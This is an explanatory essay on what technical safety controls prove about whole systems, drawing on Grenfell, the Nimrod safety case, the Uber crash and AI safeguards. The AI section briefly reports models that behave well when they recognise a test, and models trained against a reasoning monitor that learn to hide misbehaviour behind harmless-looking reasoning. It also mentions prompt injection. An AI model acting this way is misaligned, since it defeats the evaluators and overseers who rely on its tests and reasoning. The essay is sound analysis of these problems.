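# Technical safety controls within AI standards, safety cases and impact assessments

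## What a technical control can and cannot show about a whole system

A technical safety control is a specific measure that prevents, detects or limits one kind of harm. Examples include smoke alarms, emergency brakes and the software filters that block dangerous requests to a chatbot. People use such controls as evidence when they decide whether a whole system, such as a building, an aircraft or an AI service, is safe enough to use. They usually set out the decision in a risk management framework, a safety case or an impact assessment. Even when a control works, how much it counts as evidence in any of these depends largely on facts outside the control.

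The fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, is an example. In the early hours of 14 June 2017, a smoke alarm in Flat 16 woke the resident, who saw a fire at the back of his fridge freezer and called for help, according to the BBC's *Grenfell*, a summary of the official findings. Firefighters put out the kitchen fire within minutes of arriving, but the Grenfell Tower Inquiry (2019) established that it had already spread to the recently added exterior cladding, whose panels had a core of highly combustible polyethylene. Flames reached the top of the tower within 20 minutes. The fire killed 71 of the people in the building that night, and 227 escaped.

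The alarm worked as it should. If someone had tested it the day before, it would have passed. That would have been good evidence that smoke in that kitchen would wake the household, but no evidence about the cladding.

### Hazard, risk and assurance

A hazard is a potential source of harm, as the cladding was. ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide for safety standards, defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) prefers this definition for AI to the looser business one, under which risk is any effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. A control lowers the probability or the severity. The risk that remains is the residual risk, and somebody has to decide whether to accept it.

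Assurance is justified confidence that a system meets a safety claim, based on evidence that other people can examine. False assurance is confidence greater than the evidence justifies. The two are hard to tell apart, mainly because they can feel the same to the person who is confident.

Ziosi and colleagues divide risk management into five stages. An organisation first plans, setting the scope, the goals and how much risk it will accept. It then identifies risks, analyses their likelihood and consequences, evaluates whether they are acceptable, and mitigates them. It adds new controls at the last stage. If it missed a hazard at the second stage, the controls will perform just as well in their tests, but the estimate of residual risk will omit that hazard.

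### Frameworks, safety cases and impact assessments

A risk management framework organises this work across a system's life. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 as voluntary guidance with four functions: govern (set policy and assign responsibility), map (describe the system, its setting and the people it could harm), measure (test and track the risks) and manage (decide which risks to treat, and treat them). ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published the same year, sets requirements for an "AI management system", meaning the policies, roles, risk assessments and internal audits through which an organisation runs its AI work. An outside auditor can certify an organisation against it. The certificate covers the organisation's processes, so a company may hold one and still run a filter that misses a great deal.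 Ziosi and colleagues add that ISO/IEC 42001, like other AI risk standards, mainly addresses narrow AI, which is built for one kind of task. In Europe, a product that follows certain standards is presumed to comply with the law.

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. The claim states what should be true, the evidence consists of test results, records and analyses, and the argument explains why the evidence makes the claim believable. For a block of flats, the top claim might be that residents will survive a fire that starts in any one flat. The argument could break this into smaller claims: an alarm wakes the household, the walls and the building's outer skin hold the fire inside the flat, and the stairs stay clear of smoke. A test of the alarm supports the first of these. Laying out the argument this way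 shows that the claim about the outer skin has no evidence, provided that someone thought to write that claim down.

An impact assessment starts with the people a system may affect. Assessors record, usually before the system goes into use, who could gain or lose, how badly, and what the organisation will do about it. The EU AI Act requires an assessment of effects on fundamental rights for certain high-risk systems, and Canada's federal government uses a questionnaire that scores a system's risks and gives credit for mitigations. This broad approach can identify harms that no test of a filter would reveal, such as a person wrongly losing a benefit. But assessors are mostly writing predictions, and they give a control credit based on a description of it.

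### Activities that reassure without informing

A control's test results can enter all three instruments, but they are only as good as the activity that produced them. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, distinguish three purposes of safety work. "Ensurance" improves the system itself, for instance by adding a second, different means of performing a safety function. "Assessment" improves what people know about the system's safety. "Assurance", which they use in a narrower sense than justified confidence, demonstrates safety, often to people who took no part in the other work. For example, using a filter to block requests is ensurance, the developer's test of the filter is assessment, and publishing the result is assurance. One activity can also serve more than one of these purposes.

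Regulators typically assume that an exercise that can demonstrate safety would also have revealed any danger. When this assumption is false, the exercise has what Rae and Alexander call probative blindness, meaning that it gives people "subjective confidence in safety disproportionate to the knowledge it provides about real problems". The term describes one piece of work, done by particular people at a particular time, so the same technique can be informative in one laboratory and probatively blind in another.

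They searched for such activities in the records of four accidents: the battery failures on two Boeing 787s in January 2013, the blowout on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in 2010, the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, and the deaths of four workers in an Australian home insulation programme in 2009 and 2010. An activity counted if it took place, people expected to learn something about safety from it, it bore on a cause of the accident, and it left the decision-makers' beliefs unchanged.

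The Boeing 787 example is the closest to the problem of the working control. GS Yuasa, which made the lithium-ion batteries, inspected every one with a CT scanner for stray debris and wrinkles in the cell windings, and rejected fewer than one in a hundred. Investigators later found that the scanners' resolution settings were too coarse to show either defect. In 2006 the company also drove a steel nail through a cell to cause a short circuit, and concluded from that single documented test that a failure in one cell would not spread to its neighbours or start a fire. But the engineers had tested a development unit below the battery's maximum operating temperature, in a set-up that did not fully match the aircraft installation.

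Three other organisations then built on the result, each working mostly from the previous one's documents. Thales, which designed the subsystem around the batteries, used GS Yuasa's figures, Boeing used Thales's analysis, and the Federal Aviation Administration reviewed Boeing's. The final assessment put the chance of a cell venting smoke below one in ten billion per flight hour. Both incidents happened within the first 52,000 flight hours, when that rate would give about 0.000005 events.

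In the other files, people often had a warning and explained it away. The Deepwater Horizon crew tested the cement seal at the bottom of the well by lowering the pressure in the drill pipe and watching for a rise, which would indicate a leak. The pressure rose in three tests. The crew attributed this to a "bladder effect", moved the test to a smaller pipe, and accepted the steady reading there even though the drill pipe was still at high pressure. During Columbia's last flight, a modelling tool predicted dangerous damage from foam that had struck the wing. The engineers judged the tool to be conservative and discounted its prediction, and their remaining doubts faded as the finding passed up to the mission's managers. The managers asked engineers to prove that the strike was dangerous, a stricter standard than they applied to evidence that it was safe. In Australia, successive summaries reduced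 worries about incompetent installers to a worry about financial fraud, and the auditors spent their time on paperwork.

Rae and Alexander suggest seven conditions that breed this sort of failure:

- a strong prior belief that the system is safe
- a drift of purpose from safety to compliance
- a definition of success as finding no problems
- a wish for certainty and closure
- too little skill or staff to do the work properly
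- distance between the safety analysts and the people who design or run the system
- no time, money or goodwill for fixing whatever turns up

They mention the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft, whose authors set out already believing that the aircraft was safe.

The four disasters show that probative blindness happens in well-funded organisations that take safety seriously, and they illustrate its forms well. They cannot show how often it happens or tie the seven conditions to accidents, because the study has no comparison group of projects that went well. The study offers its causal claims only as cautious hypotheses, since they rest on hindsight and on a rereading of other people's reports. Its criterion is also awkward to apply when a team already believes, correctly, that its system is safe, because even a perfectly good test will leave that belief about where it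 was. The good test differs from a blind one in how likely it would have been to change the team's belief if the system had been dangerous.

### The arithmetic of evidence, coverage and independence

Take some invented numbers. An engineer thinks it 80% likely that a system is safe, and then runs a test that 95% of safe systems pass. So do 90% of unsafe ones. Of 1,000 such systems, 800 are safe and 760 of those pass; 200 are unsafe and 180 of those pass. A pass therefore raises the probability of safety to

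0.80 × 0.95 / (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.90) = 0.76 / 0.94 ≈ 81%.

The engineer's confidence has risen by one percentage point. If only 10% of unsafe systems passed, the 180 would become 20, and the probability that a system is safe after a pass would be 760/780, or about 97%. Safe systems pass at the same rate in both cases, so the whole improvement comes from the lower pass rate among unsafe systems, which a successful test does not reveal. That rate was high for GS Yuasa's CT scan, where a battery with wrinkled windings was almost as likely to pass as a sound one.

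Repeating a test until it succeeds makes an unsafe system more likely to pass. If such a system has a 10% chance on each try and the team allows three independent tries, the chance of at least one pass is 27%. A pass then supports about 94% confidence that the system is safe. The remaining doubt is over 6%, more than double the under 3% left when only one try is allowed, but the certificate looks the same in both cases.

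A second calculation concerns where a control operates. Coverage is the share of relevant uses in which the control is running, and effectiveness is the share of harmful events that it stops where it is running. The share of harm that gets through is

1 − (coverage × effectiveness).

Suppose a filter stops 99% of the harmful requests it examines and runs on 95% of traffic. Its maker will naturally advertise the 99%, which suggests that only 1% of harmful requests get through. The actual share is about 6%, because out of 1,000 harmful requests, 50 are never examined and the filter misses roughly 10 of the other 950. Improving the filter to 99.9% reduces that share only to 5.1%, whereas running the original filter on 99% of traffic reduces it to 2%.

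Even the 6% figure holds only if harmful requests are spread evenly across the traffic. That is roughly true of accidents such as kitchen fires, but people who want to get round a filter look for gaps. If half of them find the 5% of the service that the filter doesn't cover, about half of the harmful requests will succeed. To know which calculation applies, an assessor needs a threat model, which is a statement of who might cause harm, by what route and with what resources.

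When a control misses some harmful events, designers add a second one, which can greatly reduce the share that gets through. Two controls are independent when the failure of one does not make the failure of the other more likely. If two independent controls each miss 10% of harmful events, both miss the same event only 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% of the time.

Now give them a shared weakness, still with invented figures. In 5% of cases some common cause, a power cut or a cleverly worded request, defeats both at once. Each control still misses 10% overall, so in the other 95% of cases each must miss about 5.3% on its own (0.05 / 0.95). The joint miss rate becomes

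0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053² ≈ 5.3%.

That is five times the independent figure, although testing the two controls separately would give the same results as before. A third control with the same weakness would lower the combined failure rate only to 5.0%, compared with 0.1% for three independent controls, because adding controls that share a weakness cannot bring the rate below that of the common cause.

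### Five questions to ask of a control

These sums, and the accidents, suggest what an assessor needs to find out before a control counts as evidence about a whole system.

1. Which claim does the control support? Each percentage above concerns one named harm, and says nothing about a hazard that nobody listed.
2. Where does the control operate? Without the coverage, the effectiveness figure can mislead by a factor of six or more.
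3. Did the test resemble use? A test on a cool prototype, or against polite attackers, lets too many unsafe systems pass.
4. How does the control interact with other controls? Separate test results cannot reveal a shared weakness.
5. Does the control stay in force? Coverage and effectiveness are measurements at a date, and both can fall when users, attackers or the system change.

A case involving OpenAI shows why the claim matters. In June 2025 the company's automated system flagged a user's account over possible violence. Human reviewers examined the account and OpenAI banned it, but did not tell the police. Its vice president for global policy, O'Leary (2026), later explained in a letter to the Canadian government that the reviewers had seen no "credible and imminent planning". Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that Canadian police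 allege the same person killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, the following February.

Detection and the ban had both worked for that account. This supported the claim that an account that breaks the rules on violence loses access, but not the claim that the company would alert the authorities to a dangerous person, which depended on a separate threshold for referral. The controls also missed a second account. O'Leary disclosed that the company found it only after the suspect's name became public. OpenAI has since loosened its referral criteria and would now refer such a case. Nobody has established that a referral would have prevented the attack.

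### The evidence on safeguards for general-purpose AI

The International AI Safety Report 2026 is the broadest survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI systems. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote it with guidance from over 100 experts, drawing on research published before December 2025. Their findings on individual controls are fairly positive. They rate content filters as very effective at reducing accidental harm and misuse, though open to some attacks. Removing dangerous material from a model's training data can be ten times more effective at resisting later tampering than adding defences after training. Between May 2024 and August 2025, successive major models became harder to hijack through prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the system reads, but developers reported that attacks still succeeded relatively often within ten attempts.

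Evidence about a single control is hard to extend to a whole system. Bengio and colleagues find limited evidence on how well safeguards perform across the range of real uses, and wide differences in how much developers disclose. Many mature safety-critical industries require a system to meet a numerical reliability threshold, but computer scientists cannot yet offer robust, quantified assurance that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour. An assessor trying to work out a leak for a deployed chatbot will therefore often have a rough effectiveness figure from a test, but no coverage figure and no estimate of common causes.

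Test results before release do not reliably predict how a model will behave afterwards, a problem Bengio and colleagues call an "evaluation gap". In one study they cite, language models trained to sound warmer became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but scored about as well as before on standard benchmarks. Models have also become more likely to distinguish a test from real use. If models behave well whenever they recognise a test, unsafe models pass nearly as often as safe ones, and the assessor is back at 81%. Red-teaming, in which people or programs try to make the protections fail, is closer to a real attack, but a red team with little time or access can easily miss faults, so a clean result from such a team is modest evidence.

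Because every safeguard lets some failures through, Bengio and colleagues present layering, or defence in depth, as the more robust approach, and compare it to using vaccines, masks and hand-washing against infection. Those three measures work by different physical routes, but AI safeguards may not. A developer might train the model to refuse, filter its inputs and outputs, and build all of these safeguards from language models that learned from similar text. The survey notes evidence that separately developed models can process information in similar ways and so share vulnerabilities. The extent of shared vulnerability in any real product is mostly unknown, and a claim of "multiple independent layers" deserves little credit until someone has attacked the layers together.

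Controls can also weaken one another. Some developers monitor the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, looking for signs of harmful intent. If they then train the model to produce reasoning that passes the monitor, it can learn to write harmless-looking reasoning while still misbehaving, and the monitor's results would improve.

A filter on a public product does not support a safety claim about the models a developer uses internally. Outsiders rarely look at these models, and leading developers have systems more capable than the ones they sell. *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026) quotes two AI researchers, Alan Chan and Sam Manning, who warn that AI companies have in many cases not deployed safeguards on the models they use internally. This is testimony, and they give no percentage.

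Safeguards also become less reliable over time. Developers train models to resist known attacks, attackers devise new ones, and the developers train again, so last year's test result covers only the attacks and safeguards of that time. With open-weight models, whose internal parameters anyone can download, users can remove the safeguards entirely, and the developer can neither recall the copies nor make anyone install a fix. In July 2026, Bengio, co-chair of a United Nations scientific panel, warned that science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as its capabilities grow (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). Safety cases for buildings and aircraft do not offer guarantees either, so the practical question is how much confidence a particular control has earned, and for which claim.

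## The Nimrod aircraft: a safety case that missed a fatal fire hazard

A safety case can rely on a control that does not exist. The safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod, a maritime reconnaissance aircraft derived from the De Havilland Comet, credited one compartment with fire detection and suppression that it did not have. On 2 September 2006, a fire in that compartment destroyed Nimrod XV230 over southern Afghanistan and killed all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister who investigated the wider causes, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss.

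### The loss of XV230

The aircraft took off at 09:13 GMT and later took on 22,000 lb (about ten tonnes) of fuel from a tanker in flight. About 90 seconds later, at 11:11:33, the crew received two warnings almost at once, of fire in the bomb bay and smoke in the elevator bay. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230* reports that smoke then entered the cabin and the aircraft lost pressure. The crew began their emergency drills immediately, sent a Mayday at 11:14:10 and turned for Kandahar. A Harrier pilot saw flames coming from the starboard wing root and rear fuselage, and at 11:17:39, just over six minutes after the first warning, reported that the aircraft had exploded.

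Fighting in the area kept the RAF's Board of Inquiry away from the crash site, and most of the wreckage disappeared. The Board worked from the accident data recorder, part of a damaged mission tape, witness accounts and the material the first units on the scene had collected. Its account of the fire is therefore a reconstruction, although British and American accident investigators confirmed the main conclusions.

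### Fuel and hot air in one compartment

The fire started in the No. 7 Tank Dry Bay, a starboard compartment next to a fuel tank. Three design decisions over twenty years had combined to make that compartment so dangerous.

In about 1969 the manufacturer, Hawker Siddeley, fitted a cross-feed duct, a pipe that carried hot air from a running engine to start another. According to a Society of Petroleum Engineers (SPE) brief on the accident, the duct ran close to fuel pipes and through the bottom of the bay, where fuel could collect. In about 1979 British Aerospace added an air-conditioning unit, the supplementary conditioning pack, which drew air from the same duct. Crews used the unit routinely, so the duct was hot for much of a flight. In about 1989 British Aerospace fitted permanent air-to-air refuelling equipment. If a tank overfilled during refuelling, a blow-off valve could release fuel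 just ahead of the bay, and the fuel could run back along the fuselage and re-enter through joints and seals.

On XV230, fuel probably reached the hot pipe at a gap between two types of insulation. The fire broke through the pressure hull, and after about five minutes the fuel in a tank at the base of the wing began to boil and the tank burst. The Board could not tell whether this explosion broke up the aircraft or the break-up caused the explosion.

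The source of the fuel is less certain. The Board gave equal weight to an overflow through the valve and a leak from a pipe coupling. Haddon-Cave had further evidence and judged an overflow the most likely source. BAE Systems, the successor to British Aerospace, responded that the cause "will never finally be determined", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. The uncertainty matters because an overflow would mean that nothing on the aircraft had broken. The valve would have released excess fuel and the duct would have carried hot air, both as designed.

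Finding such a hazard requires examining the compartment as a whole, which engineers call zonal hazard analysis. AAPWG, a British working group on ageing military aircraft, recommends systematically searching each zone for credible hazards, then using maintenance data, surveys of the aircraft's condition and even anecdotes to estimate how probable each accident sequence is.

The two warnings the crew received came from other parts of the aircraft, and no detector covered the dry bay. According to the accident summary *NIM, vicinity Kandahar Afghanistan, 2006*, the Board listed the lack of fire detection and suppression there among the contributory factors. FlightGlobal reported that the crew did not at first know how serious the fire was because they lacked adequate fire-reporting equipment.

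### Who wrote, checked and accepted the safety case

Safety cases were well established in Britain by then. Nuclear sites had needed them since 1965, and offshore oil operators since 1992, after the explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, who led the Piper Alpha inquiry, described a safety case as a way for an operator to show itself that its activities are safe. The Ministry of Defence made safety cases mandatory for military aircraft in September 2002. The Nimrod's safety case took from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to the passages of the review quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books.

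BAE Systems carried out the first two phases of the work. The Nimrod Integrated Project Team, the Ministry's team for supporting the fleet, was the customer and carried out the third phase. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

The team was supposed to track hazards in a hazard log. Current Ministry of Defence guidance, *SMP11. Hazard Log*, describes this as a record of each hazard and its mitigations, from which nobody should delete an entry. Engineers close a hazard once it is no longer relevant, and until then the log shows that work remains.

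According to the review's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards in the Nimrod's log "Open" and 30% "Unclassified" when it handed over its work in 2004. Many of these had only a vague recommendation for further work. Hazard H73, a fire caused by the cross-feed duct, was both "Open" and "Unclassified".

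Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems deliberately did not disclose the scale of this at the handover meetings and gave the impression that the job was complete. The project team put a relatively junior person in charge of the task and accepted the reports without reading them carefully. QinetiQ sent someone poorly briefed to the critical meeting and later signed off the work without having read any of the reports. Any of the three organisations could have found the gap by counting the open entries. BAE Systems (2009) accepted full responsibility for its failings and apologised.

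### How H73 became "Tolerable"

After the handover the project team had to settle the outstanding hazards, and it graded H73 "Tolerable". Until then, a careful reader of the log would have seen that nobody had properly assessed H73. Now the reader would find a reassuring grade that rested on an assumption, while the compartment still had a hot pipe running through it and no detector or extinguisher.

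A fire that can destroy an aircraft is as severe as a hazard gets, so it could be graded acceptable only if its probability was low. George Baber, who led the project team, told the inquest that an explosion in the dry bay had been graded "improbable" and that a higher grade would have warranted further action, Army Technology reported. Several statements in the safety case made a fire look unlikely or survivable. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* compares these statements with the actual aircraft.

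| Entry in the safety case | The aircraft in service |
|---|---|
| Fire detection and suppression protect the compartment | The compartment had neither |
| The cross-feed duct is in use only during engine start | Crews routinely used it throughout flight, for air conditioning |
| Insulation keeps the surface of the ducts cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, parts of the ducting had none, and some of it was in poor condition |
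| Fuel leaks are improbable, with one coupling leak per million flying hours | Couplings leaked 30 times in a year in 1988, and by 2006 operational aircraft had a leak every fortnight |

The leak figure is the easiest to check. A leak every fortnight is 26 a year. At one leak per million flying hours, that would take 26 million hours a year, or nearly 3,000 aircraft flying continuously. The analysts may have meant the rate to apply to each coupling separately, but even with a hundred couplings per aircraft (a hypothetical number), it would take about 30 aircraft flying continuously. Yet the entry cited "in-service data" as its basis, which made it look like the best-supported of the four.

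The statement about engine starts was much closer to the truth before 1979, because the duct did not yet feed an air-conditioning unit. Haddon-Cave criticised safety cases for old aircraft as "archaeology", because their writers dig through decades-old design papers and describe the aircraft as those papers show it. Anyone who flew the Nimrod could have corrected the statement. But the operators at RAF Kinloss, where XV230 was based, did not know that the original safety case existed, and only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site, gave full access to it.

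The insulation entry would have been weak even if it had been accurate, because a pipe can be cooler than the air inside it and still be hot enough to ignite fuel. The Military Aviation Authority points out that believing in the nonexistent fire protection could also have discouraged people from thinking harder about the fire hazard.

Everyone involved believed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was weaker evidence than it looked, because for about half of that time the aircraft had flown without the permanent refuelling equipment. One warning came in November 2004, four months before the safety case was finished, when a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. Crews and engineers also already knew that fuel could escape from the blow-off valve during refuelling and re-enter the fuselage. The safety case took a great deal of effort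 but did not change the belief that the aircraft was safe, which fits what Rae and Alexander call probative blindness.

Haddon-Cave also blamed the conditions in which the project team worked. In the review's chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, he describes a 1998 report in which an airworthiness review team warned of low staffing, declining experience and a conflict between shrinking resources and growing demands. The report was dismissed in the notes of a meeting that September as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". The Ministry's logistics organisation then took on a target of cutting output costs by 20% in five years, and removed a tier of senior oversight above Baber, who said he felt "abandoned". Haddon-Cave considers these pressures a significant cause of the loss, and thinks they partly explain the team's failures but do not excuse them.

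His claim that a proper safety case would have saved XV230 is harder to assess. It assumes that the Ministry would have paid for a modification or restricted refuelling once it knew of the danger. That is likely, but the budget targets and the reception of the 1998 report leave some doubt. The narrower claim, that a competent analysis would have found the hazard, is very well supported, because most of the facts it needed were already available from the RAF's records and the aircraft itself.

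### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, an American safety engineer, thinks the problem is the safety case method itself, not just bad workmanship. Certifiers everywhere judge whether a system's risk is acceptably low, but Leveson (2016), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, stresses that they differ greatly in how they decide and on what evidence. A safety case starts from the conclusion that the system is safe and asks engineers to support it. On her account, this invites confirmation bias, the tendency to seek evidence that fits one's beliefs and discount the rest. Engineers told to prove an aircraft safe will collect successful tests and may never inspect the pipes, as they would if told to find out how the aircraft could kill its crew.

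The bias can then spread to the regulator, who ought to act as an adversary. In a mailing-list discussion, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), Andrew Rae summarised this part of Leveson's view as the regulator slipping into the same mindset as the people presenting the evidence. If that happens, approval is weak evidence that an aircraft is safe, because unsafe aircraft will pass nearly as often as safe ones.

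Leveson also cites the Nimrod as an example of a "paperwork culture" in the MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*. In such a culture, employees spend their time writing elaborate arguments for safety and little time making the system safe. One shortcoming Haddon-Cave had listed was that safety cases argue that a platform is safe instead of examining what might make it unsafe, and so become self-fulfilling prophecies. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) compares the two critics and finds that they identify the same key problems.

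The Nimrod case supports this objection only in part. Leveson would predict the shared belief that the aircraft was safe. But confirmation bias is a fault in how people search for and weigh evidence, and much of the time nobody at the Ministry or QinetiQ was searching for any. A report that set out to show how the Nimrod could catch fire would have been just as useless if nobody had read it.

Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist at Bielefeld University, doubted that safety cases were to blame. In the same discussion he asked why civil aerospace, which relies on engineers whom the US regulator authorises to approve designs on its behalf, did not suffer badly from confirmation bias too. He added in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* that he knew companies which presented the same evidence for the same equipment under both systems, and saw no difference in how the assessors approached it. This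 is one expert's experience, without measurements, but it is consistent with the Boeing 787 battery failures, which happened under civil certification. It suggests that confirmation bias threatens any approval process, so the bias is a poor reason to single out safety cases, although they are still vulnerable to it. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports research showing that a safety case free of the bias is extremely difficult to produce, and may be impossible.

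### Independent challenge, counter-evidence and reform

The usual remedy is to have someone outside the project challenge the safety case. Tim Kelly of the University of York, whose list of safety-case "traps" Haddon-Cave recommended as compulsory reading, argued that the safety-case approach depends on such a person. It needs people skilled at writing safety cases and others equally skilled at finding flaws in them, and organisations often forget the second group.

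QinetiQ was nominally the Nimrod's independent adviser throughout, which shows how little appointing an adviser achieves by itself. Cullen had heard evidence of a similar weakness in audits, where auditors tended to follow paper trails and rarely asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. To be useful, an independent reviewer of the Nimrod safety case would have needed to open the dry bay and look for the extinguisher, and would have needed the authority to withhold a signature.

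A second remedy is to write down the evidence against the claim. In its manual, the Military Aviation Authority now asks those responsible for an aircraft to name their principal areas of concern and show how they have dealt with issues that independent assessors raised earlier. This helps because a written doubt is harder to lose than one voiced in a meeting. But the Nimrod's log did contain counter-evidence, in its many open hazards, and the team still accepted the work. Recording doubts is far more useful when backed by a rule, such as one that forbids anyone to accept a safety case while a potentially catastrophic hazard remains unclassified.

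Kelly also warned of the "apologetic safety case", which engineers write after the design is final, when any serious finding means an expensive redesign or limits on how people may use the system. They are then tempted to explain each problem away. The Nimrod's safety case was written more than 30 years after the aircraft entered service. In *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject the criticism that safety cases are always written late, since many teams start early, but they accept that the worry about confirmation bias is credible.

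Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but reform them. He recommended that the Ministry bring the work back in-house and rename the documents "Risk Cases", so that the name would no longer imply that the system was safe. According to Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'*, he proposed that they should be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and document-lite. In December 2009 the Defence Secretary told Parliament that the government would create a military aviation authority and change how it managed airworthiness, according to the UK Parliament's *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement* (2009).

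The new authority kept the term "safety case", and British military aircraft still have them. The reforms have also changed practice more slowly than policy. In its manual, issued after a 2016 research report it commissioned, the authority admits that safety cases are still all too often stores of evidence with nothing connecting the evidence to the claim. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) also still uses safety cases, and appends the Nimrod shortcomings and Kelly's traps to its guide for inspectors.

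### Whether safety cases improve safety

There is little direct evidence that safety cases work. Sujan and colleagues (2016), comparing how different industries use them, noted studies that found a lack of evidence for their effectiveness as a tool of regulatory oversight. Habli and colleagues observe that supporters claim many benefits and critics raise plausible objections. They add that it is also unsettled whether most other safety activities work or are worth their cost. This is a reasonable reply to the criticism that safety cases are unusually unproven, but it is not evidence that they work.

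There is more research on what practitioners think of safety cases. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) examined this because so little was known about even safety experts' views, although standards for road vehicles, railway electronics and radioactive waste already recommended the method. Practitioners can report reliably on what a safety case costs and where they struggle to write one. It is much harder for them to know whether it has prevented accidents. The people who signed off the Nimrod's safety case would presumably have spoken well of it in 2005, the year before the crash.

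Accident statistics are not much help in judging whether safety cases work, because major accidents are rare. Suppose an industry has one every ten years on average, and safety cases would halve that rate. Ten years without an accident would have a 61% chance if safety cases work and a 37% chance if they do nothing. Someone who began undecided would then be only 62% confident that they work. Real industries also change their equipment, training and regulators over a decade, which makes the effect of safety cases even harder to isolate.

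Case studies like the Nimrod have no comparison group, because investigators rarely publish accounts of safety cases that led engineers to fix a hazard. Rae and Alexander cite an estimate that in about 20% of accidents, safety work had failed to identify a hazard it could reasonably have been expected to find. That estimate covers every kind of safety work, so it cannot show whether teams that write safety cases miss fewer hazards than teams that don't.

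## Automated driving: emergency braking and the Uber test car crash

The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018 had automatic emergency braking, built in by Volvo, that was active whenever a person drove but switched off whenever the computer did. The Nimrod, by contrast, never had the fire protection that its safety case credited.

The car was a 2017 Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own experimental automated driving system. At 9:58 p.m., on a test loop with one employee in the driver's seat, it hit a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. Uber gave the car's logs and video to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and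 Pedestrian* (2019) uses these records to reconstruct the crash, timing some events to a fiftieth of a second.

### The last six seconds

The car carried a lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance), eight radars and eleven cameras. Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, about 350 feet away, and the system tracked her from then on. But the software never classified her as a pedestrian, and it kept changing its prediction of where she would go.

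| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
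| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

Each time the label changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions and treated the object as new. Without that history, it predicted that the object would stay still. Once a label had lasted for a moment, the software assigned the object a goal typical of its kind, which for a vehicle or bicycle in a lane was usually to travel along the lane. The software therefore repeatedly left out the woman's steady movement across the road, which it needed to predict her path.

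The software also could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber knew that people did this. Its trainers used motorised dummies to prepare operators for jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers on test drives.

The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that needed braking harder than 7 m/s² (0.71 g) or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, a feature called "action suppression" delayed braking for one second while the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, or the operator took over. Uber added the delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. If the hazard remained after that second, the software braked to its limit only if doing so would prevent the collision altogether.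 Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently. In Tempe the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

It is tempting to put the death down to that one second, but the speeds in the log suggest that the delay mattered less than it seems. When the emergency began, the car was doing 43.2 mph (19.3 m/s) and was about 22.3 metres from the point of impact. Immediate braking at 7 m/s² would have reduced the impact speed to

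√(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22.3) ≈ 7.8 m/s, or about 17 mph.

But under Uber's limit of 5 m/s³, the brakes would have needed 1.4 seconds to build up to that force, and only 1.2 remained. With that limit but no delay, the car would have hit her at about 35 mph. Uber later removed the delay and raised the limit to 20 m/s³, which by the same arithmetic would have reduced the impact speed to about 23 mph. These estimates leave out the lag in real brakes, so the actual speeds would have been slightly higher.

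### Why Uber switched off Volvo's braking

Volvo's system, City Safety, warns the driver of a coming collision and brakes if the driver does nothing. Uber and Volvo gave two reasons for disabling City Safety in automated mode. Its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's, so each system might misread the other's signals, and the car's brake module had no rule for which command to prioritize if both systems sent one.

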